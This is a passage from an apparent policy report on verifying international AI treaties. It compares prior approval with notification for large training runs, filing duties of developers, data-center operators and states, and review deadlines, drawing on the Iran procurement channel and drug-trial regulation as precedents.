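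The other method is to build the permission into the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten find a version of this, called offline licensing, in three of the eight proposals, not counting the metered chips in Aguirre's essay. In a typical design, the chip's built-in software checks for a digitally signed licence before letting the chip run at full speed. The licence covers a set number of operations or period of time. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

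Licences would let a treaty body approve a long run in instalments. In the imagined run, each of the 100,000 chips performs about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP a week. If the treaty body issued weekly licences and withheld the third, training would stop after two weeks, with nearly half of the computation complete. Nobody would have to send a stop order or enter the building, but the developer would still have a checkpoint of the partly trained model. A chip that only counts operations also cannot distinguish training a new model from running an old one, so the treaty body would need another way to check that developers did not use licences issued for ordinary services to train a model.

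Such chips are also not ready for use between rivals. MIRI's draft estimates that developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable state's covert attempts to break them would take another two to five years. Replacing or modifying existing chips would take longer still. Inspectors are therefore the more realistic method for an early treaty.

Inspectors and licences cannot control chips that the treaty body does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100 chips by its distinctive cooling equipment, if nobody has tried to hide it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that MIRI's inspectors could approve, in 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP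 would take it about eight years. A refusal is therefore easier to enforce against a frontier run than against the medium-sized runs for which MIRI requires approval.

Developers could also avoid applying for approval by making a large run look like several small ones. Ansari found that existing rules lack independent checks, so they also have no independent check for this kind of evasion.

### The Iran procurement channel

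Rival states have jointly approved individual transactions before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council then required states to get its approval before selling Iran certain nuclear goods or "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. A Procurement Working Group examined each proposed sale. Its members were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Iran itself and the EU's foreign policy chief.

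The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains the procedure. A seller applied to its own government, which submitted a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal described the goods, named the exporter and importer, and included a certificate from the Iranian authorities stating where and how the buyer would use them. An incomplete proposal would probably fail, but the state could correct and resubmit it. If the goods, the companies or the intended use changed during review, the state might have to start over.

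| Step | Time limit (working days) |
|---|---|
| The Working Group reviews the proposal and can recommend approval only by consensus | 20, or 30 with an extension |
| At least two members may refer a recommended refusal to the Joint Commission, the deal's governing body | 5 |
| The Joint Commission decides, again by consensus | 10 |
| The Security Council makes the final decision | 5 |

A straightforward case could therefore take five weeks, and a disputed one could take ten. Translating the proposal took additional time, because the review period began only after translation. A referral gave supporters of a sale another hearing, but the state that had objected also sat on the Joint Commission and kept its veto.

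The deal also used notification. Suppliers did not need the Council's approval for three projects that the parties had already agreed on, including the redesign of Iran's Arak reactor. They did have to notify the Council and the Joint Commission ten days in advance and be able to verify how Iran used the goods. An AI treaty could similarly require notification for types of training run that the parties have accepted in principle and approval for the rest.

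By July 2017, about eighteen months after the channel opened, the Council had approved 12 of 18 proposals, states had withdrawn three, and three were pending (United Nations, 2017). A later UN Security Council document records that the Working Group recommended approving four of five new proposals and refusing one of three older ones. The state that had proposed the other two withdrew them. Some withdrawals may conceal refusals, because a government that expects a formal rejection can withdraw its proposal first. Even so, the United States and Iran, which each had a veto, agreed on a majority of the sales.

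The channel handled few cases, however. In the first half of 2017, the Working Group met seven times and reviewed ten proposals (UN Security Council, 2017). An AI treaty body could receive far more applications under MIRI's thresholds, since even a university laboratory with sixteen H100 chips could carry out runs that need approval.

The channel also depended on wider politics. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and gave up its seat. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, said the United States would now have to rely on other members to reject a sale, and that only a new Security Council resolution could reverse an approval. American sanctions still made much of the permitted trade risky for exporters. In the second half of 2022, the Council approved no new proposals but received eight notifications, the UN Security Council (2022) reported. By May 2025 the Working Group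 had met 99 times and had nothing to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025). UN sanctions on Iran returned that September, after Britain, France and Germany invoked the deal's clause for restoring them.

The channel is good evidence that rivals can run a joint approval procedure with short deadlines and use their vetoes sparingly. It is weaker evidence that such a procedure would work for AI. The members were reviewing equipment with known properties, but nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Most members were also judging another country's purchases, whereas American and Chinese inspectors would be judging each other's technology and could gain an advantage for their own side by refusing approval.

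### The case for approval

The main argument for approval is that some consequences of training cannot be undone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that deleting a dangerous model would not reassure other states, because there is no known way to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training produces many copies, since developers train large models on many chips at once and save numerous checkpoints. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Someone could copy a model's parameters before inspectors arrive, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider.

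A finished model is also much harder to control than a training run. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Before a model is trained, a treaty body only has to watch a limited number of large data centers, but afterwards it might have to watch every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. If the model can do AI research, a small cluster could also help produce a more dangerous successor.

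A developer that receives a stop order under a notification rule still has its checkpoint, the saved state of the partly trained model, which can be copied. Prior approval lets officials act before a checkpoint exists. Barnett adds that nobody can identify a clear point of no return in advance, so a body that waits for proof of danger may get that proof too late.

The second argument for prior approval is that it makes the developer persuade officials to allow a run. Under notification, officials who want to stop a run must find a reason before it finishes, using information that the developer chose and understands better than they do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) applies the approval principle to systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses one must show that they are following suitable safeguards, which could include security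 requirements, numerical risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a run is. Let *q* be the probability that a run causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the benefit lost by refusing a safe run. Refusal is the better choice when:

q × L > (1 − q) × C

If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as losing a safe run, refusing the run is better whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.1 percent. Current tests cannot show that the risk is below that level, and they usually cannot show that it is above it. Whoever bears the burden of proof will therefore lose most disputed cases. People who believe that a large run could kill millions want the developer to bear it. People who expect ordinary harms, such as fraud or faulty advice, estimate a much smaller loss and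 see little reason to delay useful work.

This argument has a weakness. If examiners insist on proof of safety before a model exists, they will have to refuse every ambitious run, and the approval rule will in effect be a ban on such runs. If they accept forecasts, developers have the same incentive to predict modest capabilities as under Aguirre's tiers. MIRI's draft largely avoids this problem by giving inspectors questions they can answer before training, such as whether the run is below a fixed size and uses familiar methods. It can do so only because it bans larger runs outright. A treaty that allowed some runs of 10^26 FLOP would need examiners to make the much harder judgement of whether a model will be safe before it is trained.

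### Vetoes, sovereignty and capture

A rival could refuse safe runs to hold back its competitor. Supporters of approval can answer that the threat of retaliation would discourage this, since a Chinese inspector who blocked American runs without good reason could expect the same treatment for Chinese ones. The Iran channel gives that answer some support. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent if one country has many more runs to lose, or if the leader in AI would suffer more from a general standstill than the country trying to catch up. The incentive to block also depends on the size of the run. China would gain almost nothing by blocking a $207,000 translation model but could gain months by blocking the next American frontier model, so the two-inspector rule is much more plausible at MIRI's thresholds than at 10^26 FLOP.

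Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might also leak sensitive information and that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Supervised access and the ban on removing data would prevent wholesale copying, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method. The permitted list reduces this risk because an approved run should contain few new methods, but it does less to protect valuable training data.

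Foreign inspectors with the power to keep a data center idle would also limit national sovereignty. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors checked compliance with agreed limits and had no power to license individual activities. Barnett considers world leaders unlikely to accept such verification today, though he thinks they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. Military data centers would be especially difficult to inspect, because a state may refuse to open them even if it has nothing to hide.

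Other countries have a stronger complaint. Under MIRI's draft, a medium-sized French or Indian run would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, while France and India would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The draft allows the Executive Council to admit more members. If each new member got a veto over individual runs, approvals would become rarer, as the table of decision rules shows. Giving new members a vote on general policy without a veto over runs would avoid that, but they would have less power than the two founders.

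Finally, governments or companies could gain influence over the officials who decide whether to approve training runs. China's regulators work under the Communist Party, and local officials often benefit from the success of local firms. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a prized AI company might similarly under-report training runs or disable the equipment that monitors them. In the United States, companies can lobby, and Barnett expects their political power to grow with their wealth.

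Requiring a signature from each side makes improper approvals harder, because an American developer that won over the American inspector would still need the Chinese one to sign. It doesn't prevent unjustified refusals, because one captured inspector is enough to block a run. China's civil nuclear industry suggests a partial remedy. Its regulators are not independent of the Party either, but the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections alongside them, which gives other states information that Chinese officials do not control. Under an AI treaty, international staff could review the same code and data as the inspectors and record their own recommendation. An inspector who refused a run against their advice would then have to defend the decision to the other parties.

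## Who files: the developer, the data center operator or the state

Officials and inspectors can review only what someone tells them about a training run. The developer, the data center operator and the government each know different things about it, and each may have reasons to leave something out. A treaty has to specify which of them must file and whether one filing is enough.

### What each of them knows

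The developer knows the most about a training run because it chose the model's purpose, wrote the training code, gathered the data and planned the tests. It also has the strongest motive to distort the facts, since an accurate filing may bring scrutiny or a refusal. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure facts in their reports.

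The data center operator knows its customer and its chips because it has to bill the customer and maintain the machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and read cloud companies' privacy policies to find out what information operators collect.

| Information | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Often, by giving false ones |
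| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but training would probably slow down |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some operators do | Partly, but training would probably slow down |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | The operator never sees them |

The operator in the imagined run can calculate from billing records alone that 100,000 H100 chips performed at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If its instruments show that the chips worked at 40 percent of full speed, the estimate falls to 10^26 FLOP. Power use and network traffic help it distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model. However, it cannot tell whether the customer is training on poetry or viral genomes. Before the run starts, it knows only which chips the customer has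 reserved and for how long.

A government may know nothing about a run until somebody reports it, but unlike a company, it can order developers and operators to report, demand sales records from chip distributors and question the technicians who build data centers. Of the three, the treaty directly binds only the state, so the state has the formal duty to file even when a company writes the entire filing. The practical questions are whose information the state passes on and whether the state could alter it first.

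The developer and the operator are sometimes the same company. Several leading developers own their data centers, and others have close partnerships with a single cloud company. Heim and colleagues would apply the operator's duties to a company's internal computing as well, so that a developer could not avoid them by using its own data centers. This would close a legal loophole, but the operator's filing would not be an independent check on the developer's, because the same managers would be responsible for both.

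### How the drafts divide the work

MIRI's November 2025 draft puts the duty to file on the state. Each party must report any run above the threshold by "the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", using code and data that only the developer can supply. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the state must also give the treaty body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. The register lists the chips' locations, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. If the state plans to move any AI chips, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The treaty body may also require operators to declare what their chips are doing.

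*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that national regulators license developers separately from cloud companies and data centers. Developers would need a training licence for models that will exceed 10^25 FLOP. To get one, they would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. Cloud companies and data centers would need a compute licence if they have more than 10^17 FLOP per second of computing power. To keep it, they would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

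About 100 H100 chips provide 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take them almost eight years. The compute licence therefore covers data centers far too small to complete a licensable run alone, which makes it harder for a developer to spread a large run anonymously over many small sites. But the compute licence is a standing permission, and ControlAI lists no duty on operators to report individual runs. Customer records might stay in the operator's files until a regulator asked for them.

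In Aguirre's *Appendixes*, developers register runs above 10^25 FLOP with a national agency. Data center operators, which he calls custodians of the hardware, regularly report to the same agency how much computation their hardware has performed. Once an international agreement exists, custodians also report to an international office. Later, the hardware itself sends the figures to that office, so no government or company can change them on the way. These reports can expose a false filing. The system still needs developers to register, because a report of computation already performed cannot give advance warning of a run.

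Belfield also combines approvals for developers with usage reports from data centers. The United States began to build a similar system under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. Heim and colleagues explain that American cloud companies were to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. The requirement did not cover American customers, and Heim and colleagues proposed including them.

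The drafts differ on how large a cluster must be before their rules apply. MIRI's would register clusters of more than 16 H100 chips and ControlAI's would license those of about 100 or more, while Aguirre's reserves its strictest hardware controls for those of about 1,000 or more. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart recommend excluding as many as possible of the chips that could not support a large run, to avoid burdening their owners and to save on inspections. A treaty with a low training threshold can exclude fewer chips.

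### One run in three countries

Suppose a Canadian developer plans a 29-day training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It rents 9,000 H100 chips in Japan for 9 × 10^24 FLOP of the run and 6,000 in a third country for the other 6 × 10^24. Canada and Japan have joined the treaty, but the third country has not. Neither site reaches 10^25 FLOP alone. For planning purposes, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split a run between distant data centers with little loss of efficiency.

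MIRI's draft would prohibit a run of this size. A run one-twentieth the size, with 450 chips in Japan and 300 in the third country, would use 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP and need approval.

| Draft | Filing in Canada | Filing in Japan | Filing in the third country | Gap or double filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | The government reports the whole run | The government reports too, if renting out chips counts as conducting a run | None | Possible double filing |
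| ControlAI | The developer applies for a training licence, if its home country decides | The data center needs a compute licence | None | No training licence at all, if each country counts only the computation on its territory |
| Aguirre | The developer registers the whole run | The custodian reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP | None | The international office sees only the Japanese part |

Under MIRI's draft, Canada has to report because the developer is within its jurisdiction. Japan's duty is less clear, because the text does not specify whether a company that only rents out chips "conducts" its customer's run. Two reports would be a minor nuisance, but it would be worse if each government assumed that the other was filing. The draft's article on banned research avoids this problem by also forbidding parties to host such research or provide chips for it. The commentary gives the example of a company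 in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Similar wording in the article on training would make Japan responsible for runs in its data centers.

The Canadian developer has a different problem in the third country. MIRI's draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run on site, but they have no right to enter a facility outside the treaty. Read strictly, this means the developer cannot get approval unless the third country admits the inspectors or the developer moves that part of the training.

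ControlAI's brief concerns national regulators and does not settle which country should license a cross-border run. If the developer's home country is responsible and counts the whole run, Canada requires a licence. If each country counts only the computing done on chips within its borders, Japan counts 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and Canada counts nothing. The developer would then need no training licence for a run that exceeds the threshold by half. The Japanese data center would still need a compute licence, because its computing power is about ninety times the threshold for that licence. Its operator would know the customer but would have no reason to know about the chips in the third country.

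Under Aguirre's rules, the developer registers with the authority that has jurisdiction over it, so the Canadian agency learns of the whole run. The Japanese custodian reports to Japan and to the international office. However, the *Appendixes* do not require Canada to forward the developer's registration to the office. If Canada forwarded it, the office would see that 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP were planned but only 9 × 10^24 were performed, and could ask where the rest of the training took place.

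The best rule for this example would require the developer's home state to file for the entire run, wherever the chips are, and each host state to ensure that its operators file for their share. It would also cover the reverse case, in which a developer outside the treaty rents chips in Japan. Scher and colleagues note that these chips would still be monitored, and that parties could go further and refuse to rent chips to outsiders.

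No filing rule reaches a developer that is outside the treaty and uses chips outside it. For this reason, MIRI and Aguirre both propose that parties restrict the supply of chips to outsiders. Because AI chips usually last only a few years, a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose capacity unless it could make its own, but it could still host large runs in the meantime. Heim and colleagues expect developers to move to less strict countries unless many governments adopt the same rules. If there is credible evidence that someone in such a country is working towards superintelligence, MIRI's draft also allows parties to impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks, seize the chips or take military action.

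### How two filings expose a false one

Mauricio Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors must check both that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A declaration may be false, or it may honestly describe a forbidden use. Comparing a developer's filing with an operator's helps find false declarations and some missing ones.

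Suppose the Canadian developer rents all its chips in Japan, 9,000 from one operator and 6,000 from another. It tells each operator that its run is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and files nothing. Both operators report their customer, the number of chips and the dates. When the treaty body adds up the reports, it finds that the developer used 15,000 chips over the same 29 days, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without filing.

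This works only if operators must report jobs well below the developer's threshold. If both duties began at 10^25 FLOP, neither operator would have reported anything.

| What the treaty body receives | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| A filing from the developer but none from an operator | The developer postponed the run, or is using chips that are undeclared or outside the treaty |
| A filing from an operator but none from the developer | The run is undeclared, or the operator mistook other work for training |
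| Two filings with different amounts of compute | The developer understated the run, or the two counted failed and repeated work differently |
| Two filings that agree | Both are honest, or the two filers coordinated a false account |

The treaty body would have to tolerate small differences between the developer's declaration and the operators' measurements. If the developer declared 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the operators measured 1.6 × 10^25, the developer might have had to repeat some training after a fault. A measurement of 3 × 10^25, double the declared amount, would need a much better explanation.

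A developer could also rent the chips through two shell companies, so that the reports appeared to concern unrelated customers. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Few customers rent thousands of chips at once, so operators could afford to investigate each of them. A treaty body could also issue a number for every run a developer files and forbid operators to start a large job without one. Under prior approval, the number would also serve as proof of permission.

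Comparing the two filings is a much weaker check when both filers answer to the same people. A developer that owns its data center can make the filings agree, and so can a government that wants to hide a national project, if all the documents go through it. A treaty can reduce the risk from governments by having operators file directly with the treaty body, as Aguirre proposes for custodians.

Hardware could provide a second source where no independent operator exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with built-in mechanisms that could verify how much compute and data a run used, how many parameters the model had and how much reinforcement learning it received. If such chips accounted for nearly all the significant work in a data center, its owner could also show that no large undeclared run had taken place there, which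 would help with Baker's second task for that data center. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centers, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Until then, a treaty body would have to compare documents and send inspectors.

### Who may read the filing

MIRI has changed its position on who sees information about declared runs. In the earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty body keeps this information to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every party enough information to judge whether the violation occurred. Under the November 2025 draft, the body shares the information with the United States and China from the start and may not withhold from them anything it receives or generates, but other parties have no such right.

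Scher and colleagues say the United States and China will insist on verification based on their own analysis. This is plausible, since neither is likely to trust an international official's word that the other's runs are harmless. But it means that many more people see the filings. The Canadian developer's home government would have to send a description of the run to a body that passes it to the American and Chinese governments, and the developer's main competitors are probably American and Chinese companies. Canada would have no right to read American or Chinese filings in return.

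Companies would worry most about their training code, because a competitor could copy a method from it without obtaining the model. Governments would worry about espionage and sabotage. A register that lists the location and connections of every large cluster would help an enemy plan an attack, and some of those clusters may serve armies or intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may believe it has made itself less secure.

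MIRI's main safeguard is supervised access to the code and data, with protection against copying. How well this works depends on whether the treaty body receives its own copy, which the text leaves unclear. The report to the treaty body must "include" all the code and data, yet officials may review them on site. If the files stay on site, the treaty body can pass on only its notes. If it receives a copy, its duty to withhold nothing seems to require it to send the code to both governments.

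The draft protects finished models more clearly. Parties may not access models they did not train unless the owner agrees, although the treaty body may give them summaries of its tests. But the treaty body can request checkpoints, and the duty to share everything has no explicit exception for them. Negotiators should add one, since a checkpoint is worth far more to a rival than a description of the run.

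The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a precedent for preventing leaks by staff. Scher and colleagues point out that its employees have confidentiality obligations and face criminal penalties for leaks, and that the agency still publishes detailed reports. But such penalties would not restrain a government that had received the information lawfully. To restrain governments, a treaty could borrow the rule from intelligence sharing that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's permission. This would forbid the US government to show the Canadian code to American developers. A breach would be hard to prove, because a company that learned a training method this way could claim to have invented it.

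Technical safeguards would reduce the need for such promises. Harack and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in data centers and building a separate facility that the rival states have inspected together. Computers there could examine confidential material and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run stayed below its limit. MIRI proposes more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at military and other sensitive sites. Both approaches require equipment that rivals trust, and most of it does not yet exist.

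All these objections weigh more under prior approval than under advance notification. A notice can be limited to the compute, dates, chips and location, most of which the operator already knows without seeing any code. If the notice leaks, competitors may guess when a model will appear. An application of the kind MIRI requires exposes the code and data. The developer cannot hold back the most valuable parts, because the treaty body may refuse a run if it gets too little access. The developer must also disclose them before training, so if its application fails, it will have shown its methods to a rival's officials without being allowed to train the model.

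A treaty could limit the damage from disclosure by dividing the application. All parties would receive the size, dates and location of the run, while the code and data would stay at the data center for a few named examiners. That would protect the Canadian developer from most governments, but not from the United States and China if, as in MIRI's draft, their inspectors had to read the code before signing off.

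## Review deadlines and what silence means

Officials who have received a complete filing may still fail to decide on it in time, because they have too few staff or because their American and Chinese members disagree. A treaty can set a deadline for the decision and specify whether the developer may start training if officials miss it. These two clauses largely determine how much prior approval differs from advance notification. If silence counts as permission, an overloaded treaty body in effect runs a notification system with a delay. Treating silence as refusal would instead let a backlog block training runs that the body never voted to reject.

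### Silence in MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's draft treaties have used both rules. Under Article IV of its earlier draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is approved if the treaty body doesn't respond within 30 days. The body can extend this period as many times as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, but parties may appeal excessive delays to its Director or the Executive Council.

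Suppose a government files for the three-day translation run on 1 March. If nobody responds, the developer may start on 31 March and has its model on 3 April. If an official writes on 30 March to ask for more time, the developer no longer has a start date, and the official can ask again later. Because a delay requires somebody to read the file and write a letter, the clause protects developers against neglect but does little against an official who wants to stall.

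The right of appeal is a weak remedy. Only the parties can appeal, so the developer must persuade its government to take up the case of a $207,000 run. Article IV does not define "excessive", set a deadline for deciding the appeal, or specify who may send the letter extending the period. If a single official can extend it, one who opposes a run can hold it up indefinitely. If the treaty body has to agree on an extension, a divided body will miss the deadline and the run will go ahead.

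The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues drops the 30-day clause, so its two inspectors have no deadline for answering. An overworked inspector can hold up a run without refusing it, which leaves the developer no refusal to contest. Deadlock in the Executive Council has the same effect, since proposals there fail without consensus. MIRI can tolerate such delays because it wants to halt most progress in AI and considers the loss of a translation model minor. They would be a serious defect in a treaty meant to allow most runs.

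Deadlock has the opposite effect on emergency measures. The head of the treaty body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Suppose the head lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP because someone has found a much more efficient way to train. If the United States and China cannot agree, the limit returns to 10^24 a month later. Negotiators who wanted caution in both situations would keep the lower limit in force until the Council voted to lift it.

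### Objecting instead of approving

A waiting period lets a run go ahead unless the treaty body objects in time. If the period lasted 30 days and the developer of the imagined 10^26 run filed on 1 March, it could start on 31 March, two days later than planned. Officials would have a month to study the filing, but the developer would not need a reply from them to start.

Tacit approval, which the 30-day clause provides, works in nearly the same way as a waiting period, but it gives the developer a legal permission that it could point to if the model later caused harm. When a waiting period ends, the treaty body has not approved anything.

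The larger effect of a waiting period is to reverse the result of a disagreement. Suppose the United States favours a run and China opposes it:

| Who can act for the treaty body | The run needs approval | The run needs only the absence of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Both states together | The run is blocked | The run goes ahead |
| Either state alone | The run goes ahead | The run is blocked |

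The examiners imagined earlier, who each favour 90 percent of safe runs and 30 percent of dangerous ones, show how much this matters. A rule that required two signatures let through 81 percent and 9 percent. If *n* independent examiners must instead all join in an objection to stop a run, and each favours it with probability *p*, the chance that it goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a run can proceed after the waiting period unless both examiners object, 99 percent of safe runs and 51 percent of dangerous ones go ahead. This rule is therefore a much weaker control than requiring both examiners to sign an approval, even if they are just as careful.

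If either examiner can object alone, the results return to 81 and 9 percent. The only difference from requiring two signatures is that an absent or overloaded examiner can no longer block a run by doing nothing. This is probably the best version of the middle design for two rivals, since each keeps its veto but has to use it openly and on time. A hostile examiner could still object to everything, so the treaty would have to limit the grounds for objecting.

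### Drug trials in the United States and China

Both the United States and China let companies begin most trials of new drugs unless the regulator objects by a deadline. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may start 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can also allow an earlier start. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the agency must tell the company in writing which day it received the application, so both sides know when the 30 days end.

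When a review deadline is short, objections have to take effect before appeals are finished. When the FDA revised its rules in 1987, one commenter proposed that most holds on clinical trials should take effect only after the company had used up its appeals. The agency replied, in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. If a hold had to wait for appeals, many trials would begin before anyone had ruled on the objection. The same reasoning applies to a 29-day training run, which could finish before an appeal did.

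A regulator can work under tacit approval and still stop many proposals, as the FDA's 30-day reviews of plant-based drugs show. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications to test such drugs, which the agency received through 2020. In the first 30 days, it cleared about 62 percent of them to proceed, while about a quarter ended in a hold or a withdrawal. Most of the others led to requests for information or turned out to be unnecessary. Plant-based drugs may not be typical, however.

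China adopted a similar rule after years of long delays. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the country's regulator received 8,868 drug applications of all kinds in 2014 and completed only 5,261. The backlog reached 18,597, which would have taken three and a half years to clear at that pace even with no new applications. Approving a trial of a new drug took about 500 days on average between 2011 and 2014.

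In 2015 the regulator began to charge higher fees, publish clearer criteria and punish falsified data more severely. It used the fees to hire reviewers, whose number grew from about 70 to about 800 by 2018. In July of that year it introduced a rule, described in *The China tuberculosis clinical trials consortium network*, that lets a trial go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days after the company pays its fee. The trade publication Fierce Biotech, in *China proposes shorter clinical trial reviews in efforts to accelerate drug development*, calls this a move from an authorisation-based system to an objection-based one.

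Review times fell sharply, although estimates of the earlier delay differ considerably. Jia and colleagues find that the average was below 100 days in 2021. *Balancing medical innovation and affordability in the new healthcare ecosystem in China* (Chen and Shao, 2023) gives a fall from 9–12 months to 2–3 months. The regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), puts the recent average at about 50 working days, or ten weeks, in its *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025).

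Tacit approval cannot explain most of the decline in review times, which began in 2015, three years before the rule changed. In those years the regulator also increased its staff more than tenfold, and Jia and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of the various reforms. The deadline may have kept review times from rising again, but it did not turn review into a formality. In 2021 the regulator approved 1,483 trials against 1,830 applications, or 81 percent, according to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*, although some of the other applications may have been withdrawn or still pending.

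The order of the reforms matters more for an AI treaty than the deadline. China hired its reviewers first and accepted silence as permission later. If it had applied tacit approval to every application in 2014, about 40 percent would have passed without a completed review. A new treaty body will be short of staff in its first years, so letting runs start by default would be riskiest then.

Drug reviewers also have an easier task. They can read laboratory and animal studies of the drug the company wants to test, while an official who reviews a training run has no model to examine. And a trial exposes a limited number of people to the drug, which doctors can stop giving them. The American and Chinese systems are good evidence that a regulator can process many filings by a deadline, but not that 30 days is long enough to judge a frontier training run.

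### Different rules for different risks

A treaty can apply different rules for silence to different runs. The FDA makes an exception for trials on people who cannot give informed consent, such as unconscious emergency patients. These trials need written authorisation in advance, and the agency must give its decision within 30 days, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile (2025) reproduces. The officials have a deadline, but the trial cannot start if they miss it. MIRI's drafts do not include this combination. It would suit large training runs, because a developer could complain once the deadline passed, but the run could not begin unreviewed.

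Since 2025, China has offered a faster, 30-day review for certain innovative drugs, including treatments for children and for rare diseases. In return, the NMPA explains, the company must promise to enrol its first Chinese patient within 12 weeks. This discourages companies from taking up reviewers' time with trials they may never run. A treaty body could likewise let an approval expire if the developer did not start training within a few weeks.

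Australia has both a notification scheme and an approval scheme for clinical trials. Under the notification scheme, the medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not evaluate any data when it receives a notice, and the trial can start recruiting before the TGA acknowledges the notice. Under the approval scheme, described in the TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme*, specialists examine the product's quality and safety, usually in two rounds, and a senior medical officer decides whether the trial may go ahead. Approval is mandatory only for the highest-risk class of therapies made from living cells or tissue, and even then a company can avoid it with evidence from earlier clinical use or an equivalent approval from a comparable foreign regulator.

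For everything else, the company chooses its route, if an ethics committee agrees. Nearly all choose notification (about 98 percent, according to Linear Clinical Research, a trial centre), and the TGA has never received an approval application for a medical device. AI developers would probably do the same, so a treaty that offered both routes would have to specify which runs need approval.

The Australian notice also depends on a review by another body. An ethics committee must approve every trial and is responsible for judging whether the product is safe. If its members lack the expertise, they can require the company to use the approval scheme. The national regulator can accept a notice alone because it trusts these committees. An AI treaty could similarly let national authorities or independent assessors approve runs, with only a notice going to the treaty body, but China would then have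 to trust an American assessor's judgement of an American run. Rivals are unlikely to trust each other's assessors with the largest runs, though they might for the translation model.

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, applies the opposite rule to exports of living genetically modified organisms. The importing state must be notified before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receipt to communicate its decision. If it misses either deadline, its silence does not count as consent.

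Under the protocol, the importing state can extend the 270 days only by a defined period. Time spent waiting for additional information from the exporter does not count toward the deadline. The state must give reasons for its decision unless it consents without conditions. Alternatively, it can tell the exporter in advance that the shipment may go ahead without further written consent after at least 90 days. This lets a government reserve its few specialists for unfamiliar organisms and admit familiar ones without a full decision.

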